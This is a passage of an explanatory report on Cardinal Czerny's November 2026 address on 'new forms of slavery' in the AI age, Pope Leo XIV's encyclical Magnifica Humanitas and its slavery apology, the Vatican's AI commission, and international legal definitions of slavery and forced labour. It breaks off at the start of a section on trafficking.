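# Cardinal Czerny's warning of "new forms of slavery" in the age of AI

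## What Cardinal Czerny said, and the Vatican commission on AI

Cardinal Michael Czerny, a Canadian Jesuit, coordinates the commission through which the Vatican's departments share their work on artificial intelligence. On 23 November 2026 he gave an address in Rome titled *Spezzare le catene della nuova schiavitù nell'era dell'IA*. Catholic Culture's news item *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* translates this as "Breaking the Chains of New Forms of Slavery in the Age of AI". Czerny argued that the young need intellectual humility, love of truth and a desire for peace. The language of slavery echoes Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published six months earlier, in which Leo applies it to data work, mining, trafficking and the extraction of personal data.

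### The encyclical behind the address

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and presented it on 25 May. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", and it runs to more than 240 numbered paragraphs. Brockhaus's news report from the day of publication, *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026), highlights Leo's warning against a "culture of power" that the digital revolution feeds. Leo starts from two building projects in the Bible, the tower of Babel and the reconstruction of Jerusalem. El Pregonero's *Cardenal Michael Czerny* (2026) summarises a speech of 19 November in which Czerny compared the two. He said both took a collective effort but differed in the desire behind them. At Babel people wanted total control over their own destiny, while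 in Jerusalem each family contributed its part to a common work, trusting in God's promise.

The letter belongs to Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of teaching on work, the economy, politics and peace. This teaching is usually dated from 1891, when Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum* on the condition of industrial workers. Spadaro (2026) notes in *Magnifica e ferita* that Leo XIV describes it as a communal discernment that brings the wisdom of Scripture into dialogue with the human sciences. Czerny similarly said in his November address that it helps believers work out what their faith implies in the real world. A pope who writes of slavery in this tradition is making a moral judgement. What he describes may also be slavery in law, but that needs separate proof.

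### The address of 23 November

Czerny spoke on a Monday morning at the Pontifical Lateran University, during a study day on the encyclical. The university's interdisciplinary chair, Gloria Crucis ("glory of the Cross"), organised the event. The fullest account is El Catolicismo's *Czerny*, which is in Spanish. El Catolicismo is the newspaper of the Archdiocese of Bogotá, and it credits the text to Vatican News, the Holy See's news service. Zazoom's *Czerny* (2026), on an Italian aggregator, reproduces the opening of the original report by Isabella Piro.

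Cardinal Czerny began by asking what choices we want to make to build our future, a question he believes underlies the encyclical. His premise was that education is a privileged place of formation for people who want to build that future together. He then asked his listeners, "as citizens and as believers", whether they wanted to look towards a world intent on proving that it has no need of God or towards a city of peace and a "civilisation of love". In his view, AI now affects every part of contemporary life and makes this question most pressing for the young.

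To the practical question of how to promote an all-round education he answered with three concepts.

The first was intellectual humility. Czerny said new technology gives people such fast access to unlimited information that they believe they have mastered a subject after reading a machine's summary, which may contain errors. Reality is more complicated, he said, and understanding it takes effort, patience and other people; without these, people resort to clichés or ideology, or mistake fake news for the truth.

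Czerny's second theme was love of truth. He quoted Dante's line that human beings were not made to live like brutes but to pursue virtue and knowledge, and added that this desire "is not an algorithm". He described truth as a common good that does not belong to the powerful and influential.

Czerny ended with the desire for peace. Francis Bacon held that knowledge is power, and Czerny complained that knowledge has since become a tool of manipulation, with truth bent for private gain or used as a weapon against a supposed enemy. By peace he meant more than the absence of conflict, and borrowed Leo's phrase about disarming "the heart, the mind and life".

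The published accounts of Czerny's address focus on education, and the only part of the address they report that mentions slavery is its title. El Catolicismo reports nothing about data workers, miners or victims of trafficking. The Catholic Culture item is a two-sentence editor's note under a headline, and its only support for the claim that Czerny "warns of" new forms of slavery is the title of the address. He may well have said more about slavery that the reports left out.

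Two of Czerny's remarks come close to describing a kind of slavery. He told his audience not to get trapped in superficiality and ready-made answers. He also told the students that their greatest dignity lies in being able to know the truth and love the good, and that they should let nothing and nobody take this right from them. If the title refers to these remarks, he chiefly meant a captivity of the mind. The Italian title is thin evidence for this reading, since it has the singular "the new slavery" where Catholic Culture's translation has several "forms". The distinction matters because education is an obvious remedy for a captive mind, but a much less obvious one for a person who digs cobalt under threat or whom a gang holds in a compound to run online scams.

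### The Commission

The Roman Curia, the Vatican's central administration, works through departments called dicasteries, each headed by a prefect. Some dicasteries and pontifical academies were already studying or using AI. On 3 May 2026 Leo received Czerny, then prefect of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, and approved a commission to bring this work together. Czerny recorded the decision in a rescript, a written record of what a pope has granted in an audience. He signed it on 12 May, and the Holy See Press Office published it on 16 May, nine days before the presentation of the encyclical.

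Czerny (2026), in *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi*, names seven member bodies of the commission. Four are the dicasteries for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Doctrine of the Faith, Culture and Education, and Communication. The other three are the pontifical academies for life, the sciences and the social sciences. The head of each body appoints one representative, and any change to the membership needs the pope's approval. Three more offices take part as observers: the Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which runs Vatican City.

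The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development coordinates the Commission for one year, with the possibility of renewal. The pope then assigns the role to one of the member institutions, again for a year. The coordinating body's task is to "facilitate collaboration and the exchange of information" among the members about their AI projects, including policies on the use of AI within the Holy See. The rescript does not let the Commission make law, investigate complaints or overrule a dicastery, and the Commission has no authority over any company or state.

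The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's own announcement, *Pope Leo XIV*, sets out a more ambitious role for the Commission, which is to help monitor the dangers Leo describes and assist "in ensuring that people's rights are always protected". Its planned activities are modest by comparison. Members will update one another on their research, keep talking to experts, support local Churches and follow new developments. Such a body could help a data worker in Nairobi only indirectly, by persuading others to act.

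The representatives first met on 17 June 2026 at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome. Czerny opened the meeting by observing that AI is developing at an unprecedented pace, that it affects human dignity, that the Church and the technology sector are talking to each other more, and that the encyclical has had a strong reception. Each institution then presented its work. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), the participants broadly agreed that the Commission would coordinate and share information inside the Holy See and be a point of reference for many AI initiatives. The possible first steps they named were to map existing initiatives, collect themes from the member bodies, and write guidelines on the use of AI within the Holy See.

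Progress since then has been slow, by Czerny's own account. "We are just beginning," he told the news agency Rome Reports in remarks published on 6 December. InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) reports that the group meets about once a month, is preparing a website, and plans to contact dioceses in different countries to learn what they already do. Czerny gave it three aims: to coordinate the Vatican's existing efforts, to help draft guidelines, and to be in touch with people interested in the encyclical.

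The guidelines have grown in scope since June. Czerny now hopes to propose them to local Churches as well as to the Curia, so that administrators, priests and ordinary Catholics use AI well. InfoVaticana expects them to serve as orientation for dioceses and parishes, which fits a body that cannot legislate. The guidelines concern how Catholics use AI. The three aims do not include how companies produce it or under what working conditions, although a diocese that buys software could in principle ask its supplier about both.

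### Czerny's position

The press has given Czerny several titles. Catholic Culture and El Pregonero call him president of the Commission, and Catholic World Report's *Church officials urge ‘care for workers’ amid AI race* (2026) calls him its head. InfoVaticana correctly calls him its coordinator, but in December still describes him as prefect of the dicastery, a post he had left three months earlier.

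The confusion is understandable because the rescript assigns coordination to a dicastery rather than a person. This distinction hardly mattered while Czerny was the dicastery's prefect. On 30 June, Leo appointed Sister Alessandra Smerilli to succeed him, making her the first woman to lead the dicastery (O'Connell, 2026, *Pope Leo appoints Italian sister to top Vatican post*). She took over on 1 September, with Cardinal Fabio Baggio as pro-prefect, according to the International Catholic Migration Commission (ICMC, 2026). If the role had simply followed the office, Smerilli would now be coordinating the AI commission.

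Smerilli passed the job back to Czerny. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development states that she "has entrusted the mandate for coordinating the Commission" to him as prefect emeritus. (The announcement is dated 16 May but already names her as prefect, so it must have been revised later.) El Catolicismo is therefore right to call him prefect emeritus of the dicastery and coordinator of the Commission. The rescript creates no presidency. Czerny's mandate comes from the prefect, and the dicastery itself holds the coordination for only one year, which ends in May 2027 unless renewed.

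The Lateran address is a senior cardinal's reading of a papal document. It is not an act of the Commission and does not have the standing of the encyclical. But Czerny had worked on slavery in the literal sense long before he spoke about AI. Before he became prefect in 2022, he ran the Vatican's section for migrants and refugees, whose work includes combating human trafficking.

### His other statements on AI in 2026

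Czerny had already made many of the November address's points in May. In *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny* (2026), the speech he gave when helping to present the encyclical, he organised his remarks around ingenuity, conscience and care. He praised AI as a great achievement of human ingenuity and called the debate about machine consciousness a serious philosophical question, still open to various interpretations. Under "care" he warned that the most advanced systems need energy infrastructure on a massive scale, and said that the future "depends decisively on education". By education he meant forming people who can use powerful tools without losing their inner freedom, and take in a great deal of information without giving up their critical judgement. He also quoted Leo's point that technology follows no predetermined path, which he repeated at the Lateran. In May he acknowledged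 that AI can concentrate power, worsen inequality and leave behind people already on the margins, but he did not mention the workers who label data or mine minerals.

On 25 September, Czerny appeared on the Catholic broadcaster EWTN with Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, who leads the American bishops' task force on AI and human dignity. Czerny said that Catholic social teaching requires investors and managers to recognize that they "owe care to the workers". Workers are "not just cogs in the machine", he said, and leaders of the AI industry should not pursue profit or try to win the race at the expense of human dignity. He was less combative about unemployment. He thought people were treating jobs as a zero-sum game, and he wanted to ask how far AI could help create more meaningful work. His statement about care for workers bears more directly on exploitation than any of his others, because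 it puts a duty on the employer. But Catholic World Report reports that he spoke of the industry's own "people and employees", and many data workers are contractors several steps removed from the company whose model they help to train.

In an interview with the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, which Kathpress reported on 11 October in *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, Czerny called stricter rules for AI indispensable. He said that if cars had arrived all at once in a world without traffic rules, people would soon have felt very unsafe, perhaps after some early enthusiasm, but cars spread slowly and the rules developed alongside them. AI is moving much faster, and he thinks it makes people so uneasy because it lacks comparable safeguards. He was struck that the heads of the big AI companies were themselves giving warnings, and could think of hardly any precedent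 for the people most deeply involved being among the first to raise the alarm, except "perhaps some nuclear physicists". He was not confident that regulation would succeed, and cited the decay of negotiated security arrangements and the failure to deal with climate change. Kathpress does not report which rules he wants.

On 19 November, four days before the Lateran address, Czerny spoke to specialists at the fifth European AI Forum. He asked for authority "from below". He said leaders should stay close enough to communities to see what is happening to their work, communication and schooling, and should treat supervision and regulation as part of building together. In Sofia that same month, according to a summary on Zazoom, he defended human responsibility in the military use of AI.

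Czerny seems to suggest different remedies to different audiences. He spoke to students about humility and truth, to employers about their duties to workers, and to newspaper readers about regulation. Reports of the Lateran address don't mention employers or regulators, but he had spoken about both in the two months before it.

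## What the encyclical Magnifica Humanitas calls new forms of slavery

The title of Czerny's address nearly repeats a heading in the fourth chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, "Breaking the chains of new forms of slavery", which covers paragraphs 173 to 179. Just before that heading, Leo discusses platforms that exploit people's weaknesses to hold their attention, and the mass collection of data to predict and influence what they do. He regards both as threats to freedom but calls neither slavery. So if Czerny mainly meant a captivity of the mind, he applied the heading to a subject that Leo treats in the preceding part of the chapter.

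### What Leo compares to slavery, and how strongly

Leo is most definite about human trafficking. In paragraph 175 he writes that it "must be recognized as a contemporary form of slavery", and that anyone who tolerates it becomes in some way complicit. He refers to criminal networks that use online platforms, messaging systems, anonymous payments and profiling to find, control and move their victims, very often minors.

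Paragraph 173 of Magnifica Humanitas counts data work and mining among "various forms of servitude directly linked to the digital economy". "Servitude" is a softer word than "slavery", which appears in the heading above the paragraph but not in the paragraph itself. The encyclical says that millions of people label data, train models and moderate content in demanding conditions for minimal wages, and that many of them are young people, mostly women. It calls mining "even harsher" and describes children and adolescents crushing the material that yields rare earth elements, which electronics makers need.

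For personal data, Leo draws a comparison with colonialism instead, which he writes in paragraph 178 "no longer dominates only bodies, but appropriates data". He mainly means health records, genetic maps and population data from fragile regions with little geopolitical weight, which outsiders often collect in the name of aid or research. Whoever controls such data can decide before everyone else who will get medicines and investment. Leo wants people to get back their data and have a say in who uses it and for whose benefit. Here too he does not mention slavery, although the paragraph is under the same heading.

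He is most cautious about debt, which he raises in paragraph 172, before the heading. He writes that certain forms of "structural indebtedness" keep entire peoples dependent and reflect a mentality that tolerates relationships of subordination "akin to slavery".

### The argument

Leo does not number his steps, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI depends on labour and raw materials that its users do not see.
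2. Some of that labour uses people as mere means to other people's profit or convenience.
3. What makes slavery wrong is that it treats people as commodities, as mere means.
4. So the Church's condemnation of slavery applies to this labour too.

It is hard to dispute that AI depends on hidden labour. As Leo writes, "Nothing in the world of AI is immaterial or magical." How much of this work uses people as mere means is a question of fact, and the answer probably differs between a labelling office and a mine. Leo bases his case on physical harm to workers, whose bodies he says are "scarred, injured and worn down" so that computing can continue without interruption.

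The claim that slavery is wrong because it treats people as things has a long history in Catholic teaching. In *In Plurimis*, his 1888 encyclical on abolition, Leo XIII complained that the ancients regarded slaves "not as persons, but as things". Clarke and Stiver (2026), two scholars of human trafficking, take up the same thought in their response, *New Forms of Slavery in the World of AI*. They read Leo XIV as warning that people lose the essence of who they are to the extent that they become commodities in a network of transactions.

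But the claim is too broad, because Leo describes people being used as a means without calling it slavery. In the same chapter, he says that companies that sacrifice jobs for profit forget that a person is an end and not a means, and he makes the same complaint about platforms that exploit human weakness.

It also leaves out the master's control over the slave. Leo XIII recounts with approval how the Church Fathers taught that masters had lawful rights over the work of their slaves, but no right to treat them cruelly. Saint John Chrysostom wanted slaves to count as nearly the equals of family and friends. A slave in such a household might rarely feel like a thing, but would still be a slave, because the master would decide whether they could leave. This suggests that control over a person is a large part of what makes slavery wrong, and that it separates slavery from a bad job. An employer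 who pays a content moderator badly may be exploiting her. If he also keeps her passport and threatens her when she tries to resign, his conduct is much closer to slavery.

There is a historical reason to distinguish slavery from bad employment. In an essay for Commonweal, the historian John McGreevy quotes John Hughes, a nineteenth-century archbishop of New York, who saw no real difference between the relations and obligations of slave owners and those of "masters of hired servants". Blurring the line made slavery look like ordinary employment. Leo blurs it for the opposite purpose, to make bad employment look as serious as slavery, but a reader who accepts that the two are continuous also concedes part of Hughes's argument.

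Leo's premises imply that some of the labour behind AI is wrong for part of the reason that slavery is wrong, but not that this labour is slavery or is equally grave. Similarly, fraud and armed robbery both take what belongs to someone else, but that doesn't make fraud a form of robbery.

Leo's defenders can reply that he distinguishes between these practices. He calls trafficking slavery, data work and mining servitude, and the taking of data colonialism, and he says debt reflects a mentality that tolerates something akin to slavery. CAPP-USA, the American affiliate of a Vatican foundation that promotes Catholic social teaching, reads him this way in *Why Did Pope Leo XIV Apologize for Slavery?* It says the danger is not that AI is slavery "in a simple one-to-one sense" but that old patterns of domination can return in technological form.

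This reply works well for the individual paragraphs, but less well for the heading and for paragraph 179, where Leo writes of "new forms of slavery" without making any distinctions. The grading is also easy to miss. McLellan (2026), in *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war*, a news story from the day after the presentation, lists people "condemned to data labeling" among the new forms of slavery, whereas Leo had described them as "engaged in essential yet largely unseen activities".

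### The Church's own record

In paragraph 176, Leo XIV writes that many individuals and even Church institutions owned slaves in antiquity and the Middle Ages. In the early modern period, the papacy acted several times, at the request of kings, to "regulate and legitimize forms of subjugation", including in certain cases the enslavement of "infidels". The Church did not condemn slavery formally, absolutely and universally until the nineteenth century, notably under Leo XIII. Leo XIV calls this history "a wound in Christian memory" and asks for pardon in the name of the Church.

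Leo's footnote names four papal bulls, or formal decrees, from 1435, 1442, 1452 and 1455. The two by Nicholas V are the most damning. In *Dum Diversas* (1452) he permitted the king of Portugal to conquer Muslims, pagans and other non-Christians and "to reduce their persons to perpetual slavery", as Winfield and Santalucia (2026) quote it in *Pope Leo XIV makes historic apology for Vatican's role in legitimizing slavery*. The translation in Searchable Museum's *Present to Past* has "perpetual servitude", which is a reason not to read too much into the difference between Leo's two words for data work and trafficking. Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *African Laborers for a New Empire* quotes the same permission from *Romanus Pontifex* (1455). These grants are hard to attribute to one pope's lapse because, according to Christopher Kellerman, a Jesuit who has written a history of slavery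 and the Church, later popes confirmed or renewed them in 1456, 1481 and 1514.

The bull of 1435, *Sicut Dudum*, is an odd one to cite, because in it Eugenius IV excommunicated anyone who enslaved Canary Islanders who had become Christians or were seeking baptism, and the penalty stood until the offender freed them. Tom Nash, a Catholic apologist whom Arnold interviews in *Pope Leo XIV builds on teachings of prior pontiffs*, says that Eugenius wanted above all to oppose the mistreatment of African natives. CAPP-USA also finds the citation puzzling, and suggests that Leo meant to show the papacy's inconsistency. Leo may simply have cited the bull as an example of regulation. His sentence covers popes who regulated subjugation as well as popes who legitimised it, and protecting converts while leaving slavery in place is a form of regulation.

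Leo omits some of the best evidence in the papacy's favour. In *Sublimis Deus* (1537), Paul III declared that the Indians of the Americas and other peoples, even those who had not converted, should enjoy their liberty and property, and that any enslavement of them would be null. Arnold reports that the bull applied despite anything issued earlier, and so in effect superseded Nicholas V's bulls. But the Vatican never formally rescinded the older bulls, as Winfield and Santalucia point out. Three centuries later, a pope was still lamenting that many Christians practised the slave trade.

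In his 1839 letter *In Supremo Apostolatus*, Pope Gregory XVI forbade Catholics to reduce anyone to servitude, take part in the slave trade or defend it. He did not tell owners to free the people they already held, and Catholic slaveholding societies often concluded that he had condemned only the trade. McGreevy agrees that slavery itself remained permissible in theory. As late as 1866, the Holy Office, then the Vatican's doctrinal authority, held that slavery did not contravene "natural or divine law". Leo XIV cites this ruling against his own institution in a footnote to the encyclical.

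Leo XIII wrote *In Plurimis* to the bishops of Brazil as their country was abolishing slavery. He called the system "wholly opposed to that which was originally ordained by God and by nature", but his version of the history is very different from Leo XIV's. He wrote that the popes had always done their best for slaves and that the Church had been wise not to free them too hastily. His account of papal action against the new colonial slavery starts with a protest by Pius II in 1462, omits Nicholas V, and credits Leo X with helping the kings of Portugal and Spain to root out the abuse. By Kellerman's account, Leo X renewed the Portuguese grants in 1514. McGreevy calls Leo XIII's claim that the Church had always opposed slavery in principle a "theological sleight of hand". Two years later, in *Catholicae Ecclesiae* (1890), Leo XIII repeated that the Church had tried to eliminate slavery "from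 the beginning". Leo XIV drops this claim and writes that the Church took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery was incompatible with human dignity.

Historians therefore support most of paragraph 176, but some of it is less convincing. Leo says there has been "a continuous affirmation" of the dignity of every human being throughout history. That is hard to reconcile with Nicholas V allowing a king to enslave people for ever. Leo also warns against judging the past by moral criteria that matured later, which is fair up to a point. But Paul III defended the liberty of non-Christians only 82 years after *Romanus Pontifex*, so the idea was hardly beyond the thinking of Nicholas's time.

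In his apology, Leo became the first pope to publicly acknowledge that popes gave European rulers explicit authority to enslave. John Paul II, visiting Cameroon in 1985, asked Africans to forgive the Christians who had taken part in the slave trade, but did not mention his predecessors. In 2023 two Vatican dicasteries distanced themselves from the bulls of 1452 and 1455 but insisted, according to Angelus News, that the bulls had "never been considered expressions of the Catholic faith".

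Catholics disagree about what this means for doctrine. Nash says it changes nothing, because Nicholas V was making practical judgements about a particular time and place, not trying to teach the whole Church. McGreevy thinks it may matter more. Leo speaks of a development of doctrine, and McGreevy observes that the word "development" unsettles some theologians because it implies that teachings that look settled might one day change. He does not claim to know whether Leo has any other teaching in mind.

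### Why the apology matters to the argument

In paragraph 177 Leo writes that the memory of past "complicity and blindness" becomes "a call to vigilance". Christians who professed the dignity of every person lived alongside slavery for centuries, and most did not see the contradiction. People who profess it today may be making the same mistake about the labour behind their phones and chatbots. Leo argues that the Church has to speak now if it does not want to ask for pardon again. The historian Anthea Butler told Winfield and Santalucia that Leo also needed the apology to be credible in addressing "the current issues of technological enslavement".

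An institution that once failed to recognise slavery may well be failing again somewhere, which is a good reason to look hard for it. But that record is not evidence that data labelling in particular is slavery. Determining that requires looking at how the workers live and whether they can leave.

"Blindness" also seems too gentle a word for 1452. Nicholas V knew what he was granting, and Leo concedes in his footnote that political and at times economic needs "overcame the demands of the Gospel". If the popes of the time went wrong partly because they had something to gain, institutions should now examine their own interests too. For the Church, this would mean asking which technology companies it buys from and invests in. Leo's practical commitment in paragraph 177 is narrower. He calls on the Church to denounce trafficking and support efforts to prevent it and to protect, free and rehabilitate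 its victims, but does not mention data workers or miners there.

### Three demands

In paragraph 179, Leo calls for three kinds of action against these forms of slavery. Technology supply chains should become more transparent, so that nobody gains a competitive advantage from hidden exploitation. Companies and investors should check for risks of abuse in advance, and should give priority to protecting workers, fighting forced labour and assessing the social impact of data-driven business models. Digital platforms should cooperate with authorities and civil society to keep traffickers from using their communication, payment and profiling tools to recruit and control victims.

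The demands fit the harms reasonably well, except that none of them deals with debt. Leo does not say in this paragraph who should check that companies comply or what should happen to those that don't. Earlier in the chapter, though, he calls for international regulation and urges trade unions to represent workers in new kinds of jobs. He also says nothing here about education, the subject of Czerny's address. Teaching students intellectual humility may eventually lead some of them to run companies that inspect their suppliers, but Leo is asking companies to do this now.

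### How people responded

Most of the early responses concerned the apology, and those from Black Catholics in the United States ranged from gratitude to impatience. The historian Shannen Dee Williams called it a "monumental step" towards truth-telling and reparation. Braxton (2026), a bishop, welcomed it as "long overdue" in *Paragraph 176 of 'Magnifica Humanitas' and Pope Leo XIV's apology* and asked whether the pope's words have come too late to have an impact. Butler (2026), in *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo apologizes for Vatican's role in slavery*, was harsher and called the apology a crumb from the Communion table.

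The most substantial criticism came from Bryan Massingale, a priest who teaches ethics at Fordham University. In Barone's *Pope's slavery apology draws praise as Jesuit slaveholding legacy turns to reconciliation* (2026), he credits Leo with admitting that enslavers acted with the Church's official approval. But he calls the paragraph "a very limited step" because Leo never says that this enslavement was racial or that the Church supported an ideology of white supremacy. The omission also affects the argument about AI. Leo identifies today's data workers by age and sex, and the people whose data outsiders take by region. If race influenced whom Europeans enslaved, readers may ask whether it still influences who does the worst work.

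JURIST's *After Pope Leo's Slavery Apology, the Harder Reckoning Begins* (2026), a legal commentary, treats the apology as more than symbolic and looks for a way forward. Clarke and Stiver observe that Leo does not make clear whom he is apologising to or what he will do about it. Georgetown University has had to decide what to do about its own history, since in 1838 the Jesuits sold 272 enslaved people to help keep it solvent. The university has pledged to raise $100 million for a foundation that descendants of those people set up with the Jesuits. At a discussion of the encyclical there on 9 November, two weeks before Czerny's address, the journalist Rachel Swarns said Leo had made it clear that efforts at atonement "should be happening now", according to Catholic Standard's *At Georgetown University, panelists see pope's apology on slavery*.

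Fewer people took up the passage on AI labour, and those who did mostly approved. The theologian Léocadie Lushombo, who spoke alongside Czerny at the presentation in May, called Leo's concern for digital workers "prophetic". In *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* (2026), McKeown urges people who use AI to "care about knowing" how their use affects others. This comes closest to connecting Czerny's theme with Leo's, because it extends the love of truth to knowing who did the work.

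The anti-slavery organisation Walk Free endorsed the call for transparency and due diligence. Its *Pope Leo adds to growing concerns about modern slavery risks* (2026) says that many of the sectors behind AI, from mineral extraction to content moderation, "already face elevated risks of forced labour". This claim is more careful than Leo's heading and easier to check. Walk Free also wants workers and survivors to help design the remedies, a role Leo does not give them in paragraph 179.

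Clarke and Stiver count 21 uses of "slavery" in the encyclical and four of "trafficking". They note that specialists disagree considerably about which label suits the wide range of abuses both words cover, but do not object to Leo's choice. Several of the 21 uses refer to historical slavery, where nobody disputes the word.

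## How international law defines slavery, forced labour and trafficking

International law treats slavery, forced labour and human trafficking as separate wrongs, defined mainly in four treaties from 1926, 1930, 1956 and 2000. A worker can be a victim under several of these treaties at once.

### Slavery and the practices similar to it

The United Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1955), the amended text of the 1926 treaty, defines slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". These powers typically include selling, lending, using, profiting from or destroying a thing. Because of the words "any or all", a person may be a slave even if the master exercises only some of them. The definition does not mention low pay, long hours or cruelty.

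The 1926 treaty is much more lenient about forced labour. Governments promised only to keep it from "developing into conditions analogous to slavery", and they could go on demanding it for public purposes. Many of them ran colonies that depended on it. The drafters evidently thought that forced labour was not always slavery.

A 1956 supplementary treaty covers four "practices similar to slavery". *Slavery Convention*, a history that the international law professor Allain wrote for the UN in 2017, lists them as debt bondage, serfdom, servile marriage and the exploitation of children whose parents or guardians hand them over. A serf is a tenant who must live and work on someone else's land and cannot change that status. Servile marriage includes selling a bride who has no right to refuse.

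Debt bondage matters most for modern supply chains. It arises when people pledge their own work, or the work of someone under their control, as security for a debt, and the creditor does not deduct the fair value of that work from the debt. It also arises when the length and nature of the pledged work have no limit. An employee who repays an advance at a fair rate over six months is not in debt bondage.

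In February 1956 the draft title still used the word "servitude" for these practices. The drafters dropped it because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had pledged in 1948 that nobody should be held in slavery or servitude, while some governments wanted to end the practices only "progressively and as soon as possible". Ten years later the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights banned servitude without defining it. So when Leo XIV calls data work and mining "servitude", he is using a word for something international law forbids.

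### How courts apply the ownership test

International courts have held that slavery can still exist even though nobody can lawfully own another person today. Allain explains that "status" refers to a person's legal position and "condition" to their actual situation, and either is enough to meet the definition of slavery.

The leading case arose from the war in Bosnia. Dragoljub Kunarac, a Bosnian Serb soldier, and an accomplice kept two women in a house for about six months. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) found that the men had deprived the women of any control over their lives and treated them as property. It sentenced Kunarac to 28 years in prison for this and other crimes.

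The appeals judges upheld the finding of enslavement. *Kunarac et al* (2002), from the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor, sets out their reasoning. There is no "right of ownership over a person" in law, so the test is whether someone exercises the powers that ownership would bring. The signs include control of movement, psychological control, measures to prevent escape, threats, cruel treatment and forced labour. Duration matters, but there is no minimum. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the victim refused consent, although consent can be evidence about how much control the accused had.

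The judges also quoted a Nuremberg judgment of 1947: "There is no such thing as benevolent slavery." According to that judgment, people who are well fed and comfortably housed can still be slaves if someone unlawfully holds them by force. But in another case, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, judges held that imprisonment and its duration did not by themselves prove sexual slavery.

The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in *Siliadin v. France* (2005). A Togolese teenager had worked in Paris for years as an unpaid servant, without her passport and afraid of the police. The court found forced labour and servitude but not slavery, because the couple who kept her had no genuine legal right of ownership. This is hard to reconcile with *Kunarac*, because no modern state grants such a right, so nobody could count as a slave under this test.

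*The Queen v Tang* (2008), decided by the High Court of Australia, was a less obvious case. Wei Tang owned a licensed brothel in Melbourne where five Thai women worked. According to the judgment, all five had worked in the sex industry before and agreed to come, though they did not always know the precise terms. Tang had a 70 per cent share in a syndicate that bought four of them for $20,000 each. Each woman then owed about $45,000. Every customer reduced the debt by $50, so she had to serve up to 900 customers to clear it. At $110 a visit, those customers would have paid $99,000.

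Tang kept the women's passports, partly to stop them from running away. She also housed and fed them well, and did not lock them in. Two of them paid off their debts, got their passports back, and from then on earned money and chose their own hours.

According to Kissane, Tang's barrister argued that there was no legal basis for stretching slavery to cover debt bondage and trafficking. The judges upheld the convictions six to one. The High Court of Australia's summary, *The Queen v Wei Tang* (2008), identifies four critical powers that Tang exercised. She could make each woman an object of purchase, use her almost without restriction while the contract lasted, control her movements, and take her services without commensurate pay. The prosecution did not have to prove that Tang thought of the women as slaves.

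Chief Justice Murray Gleeson warned in the same judgment that harsh and exploitative working conditions do not by themselves amount to slavery. These women had been bought and controlled, which set them apart from other badly treated workers.

In 2012, a group of lawyers, historians and other scholars tried to turn such rulings into general guidance. Their *Bellagio-Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery* interpret the powers of ownership as control over a person that would "significantly deprive that person of his or her individual liberty", with the intent to exploit. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights drew on the Guidelines in 2016, in a case about workers on a Brazilian ranch. Allain sums up the resulting test as control "tantamount to possession".

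The test still leaves a lot to judgement, because control comes in degrees. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor has since issued a policy that goes further beyond literal captivity. JURIST's *International Criminal Court issues new anti-slavery guidelines* describes how the policy treats family separation, control over reproduction and punishment for attempted escape as markers of enslavement. The policy guides prosecutors but does not bind the judges.

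### Forced labour

The International Labour Organization's *International Labor Convention (No. 29)* (1930) defines forced labour as work that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and for which that person "has not offered himself voluntarily". The treaty exempts military service, normal civic obligations, convict labour under public control, emergencies and minor communal services. It originally let colonial authorities demand up to sixty days' labour a year from men aged 18 to 45, though never underground in mines. Allain notes that these transitional rules formally expired only with a 2014 protocol.

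The European Labour Authority's *Forced labour* misquotes the definition as work exacted "whether or not under the menace of any penalty". This wording would remove the requirement of a threat, although the same page lists a penalty as one of the definition's three elements.

The penalty can be non-violent, such as psychological pressure or the retention of identity papers, according to *Forced labour*, an entry on a business ethics site. Andrees (2008), in *Forced Labour and Human Trafficking*, a handbook for labour inspectors, explains that the definition covers every type of work, whether or not the employment is legal. Guidance from the International Labour Organization (ILO), quoted by WikiRate, defines forced labour by the relationship between the person and the "employer", not by how arduous or hazardous the work is.

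People can also enter a job freely and lose their freedom later. The ILO's 2012 survey guidelines, as reproduced in the Chocolate Glossary, recognise coercion both at recruitment and during the job, for example to impose tasks that were not part of the agreement. The International Trade Union Confederation's *What is forced labour?* summarises forced labour as being "not free to leave" because of threats, debts or other coercion.

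Someone who takes a terrible job to avoid hunger has little choice, but on the usual ILO view economic need alone does not make the work forced, because the employer is not threatening anyone. India's Supreme Court took a broader view in 1982, holding that paying less than the minimum wage is forced labour under the Indian constitution because hunger can compel a person as effectively as a threat. If other courts followed this ruling, much low-paid work would count as forced.

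To help people recognise forced labour, the ILO published eleven indicators in 2012:

- abuse of vulnerability
- deception
- restriction of movement
- isolation
- physical and sexual violence
- intimidation and threats
- retention of identity documents
- withholding of wages
- debt bondage
- abusive working and living conditions
- excessive overtime

Labour inspectors, police, trade unionists and charities use the list to decide which cases need a closer look, and American customs officials use it when deciding whether to block imports. Sometimes a single indicator is enough to imply forced labour, and sometimes it takes several. An employer keeping workers' passports locked away is much stronger evidence than excessive overtime, which is common in jobs that people can leave. An inspector who finds excessive overtime still has to ask what happens to a worker who refuses it.

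### Trafficking

The United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000), usually called the Palermo Protocol, defines trafficking by three elements, which RESPECT's *The concept of exploitation in the Trafficking in Persons Protocol* sets out as follows:

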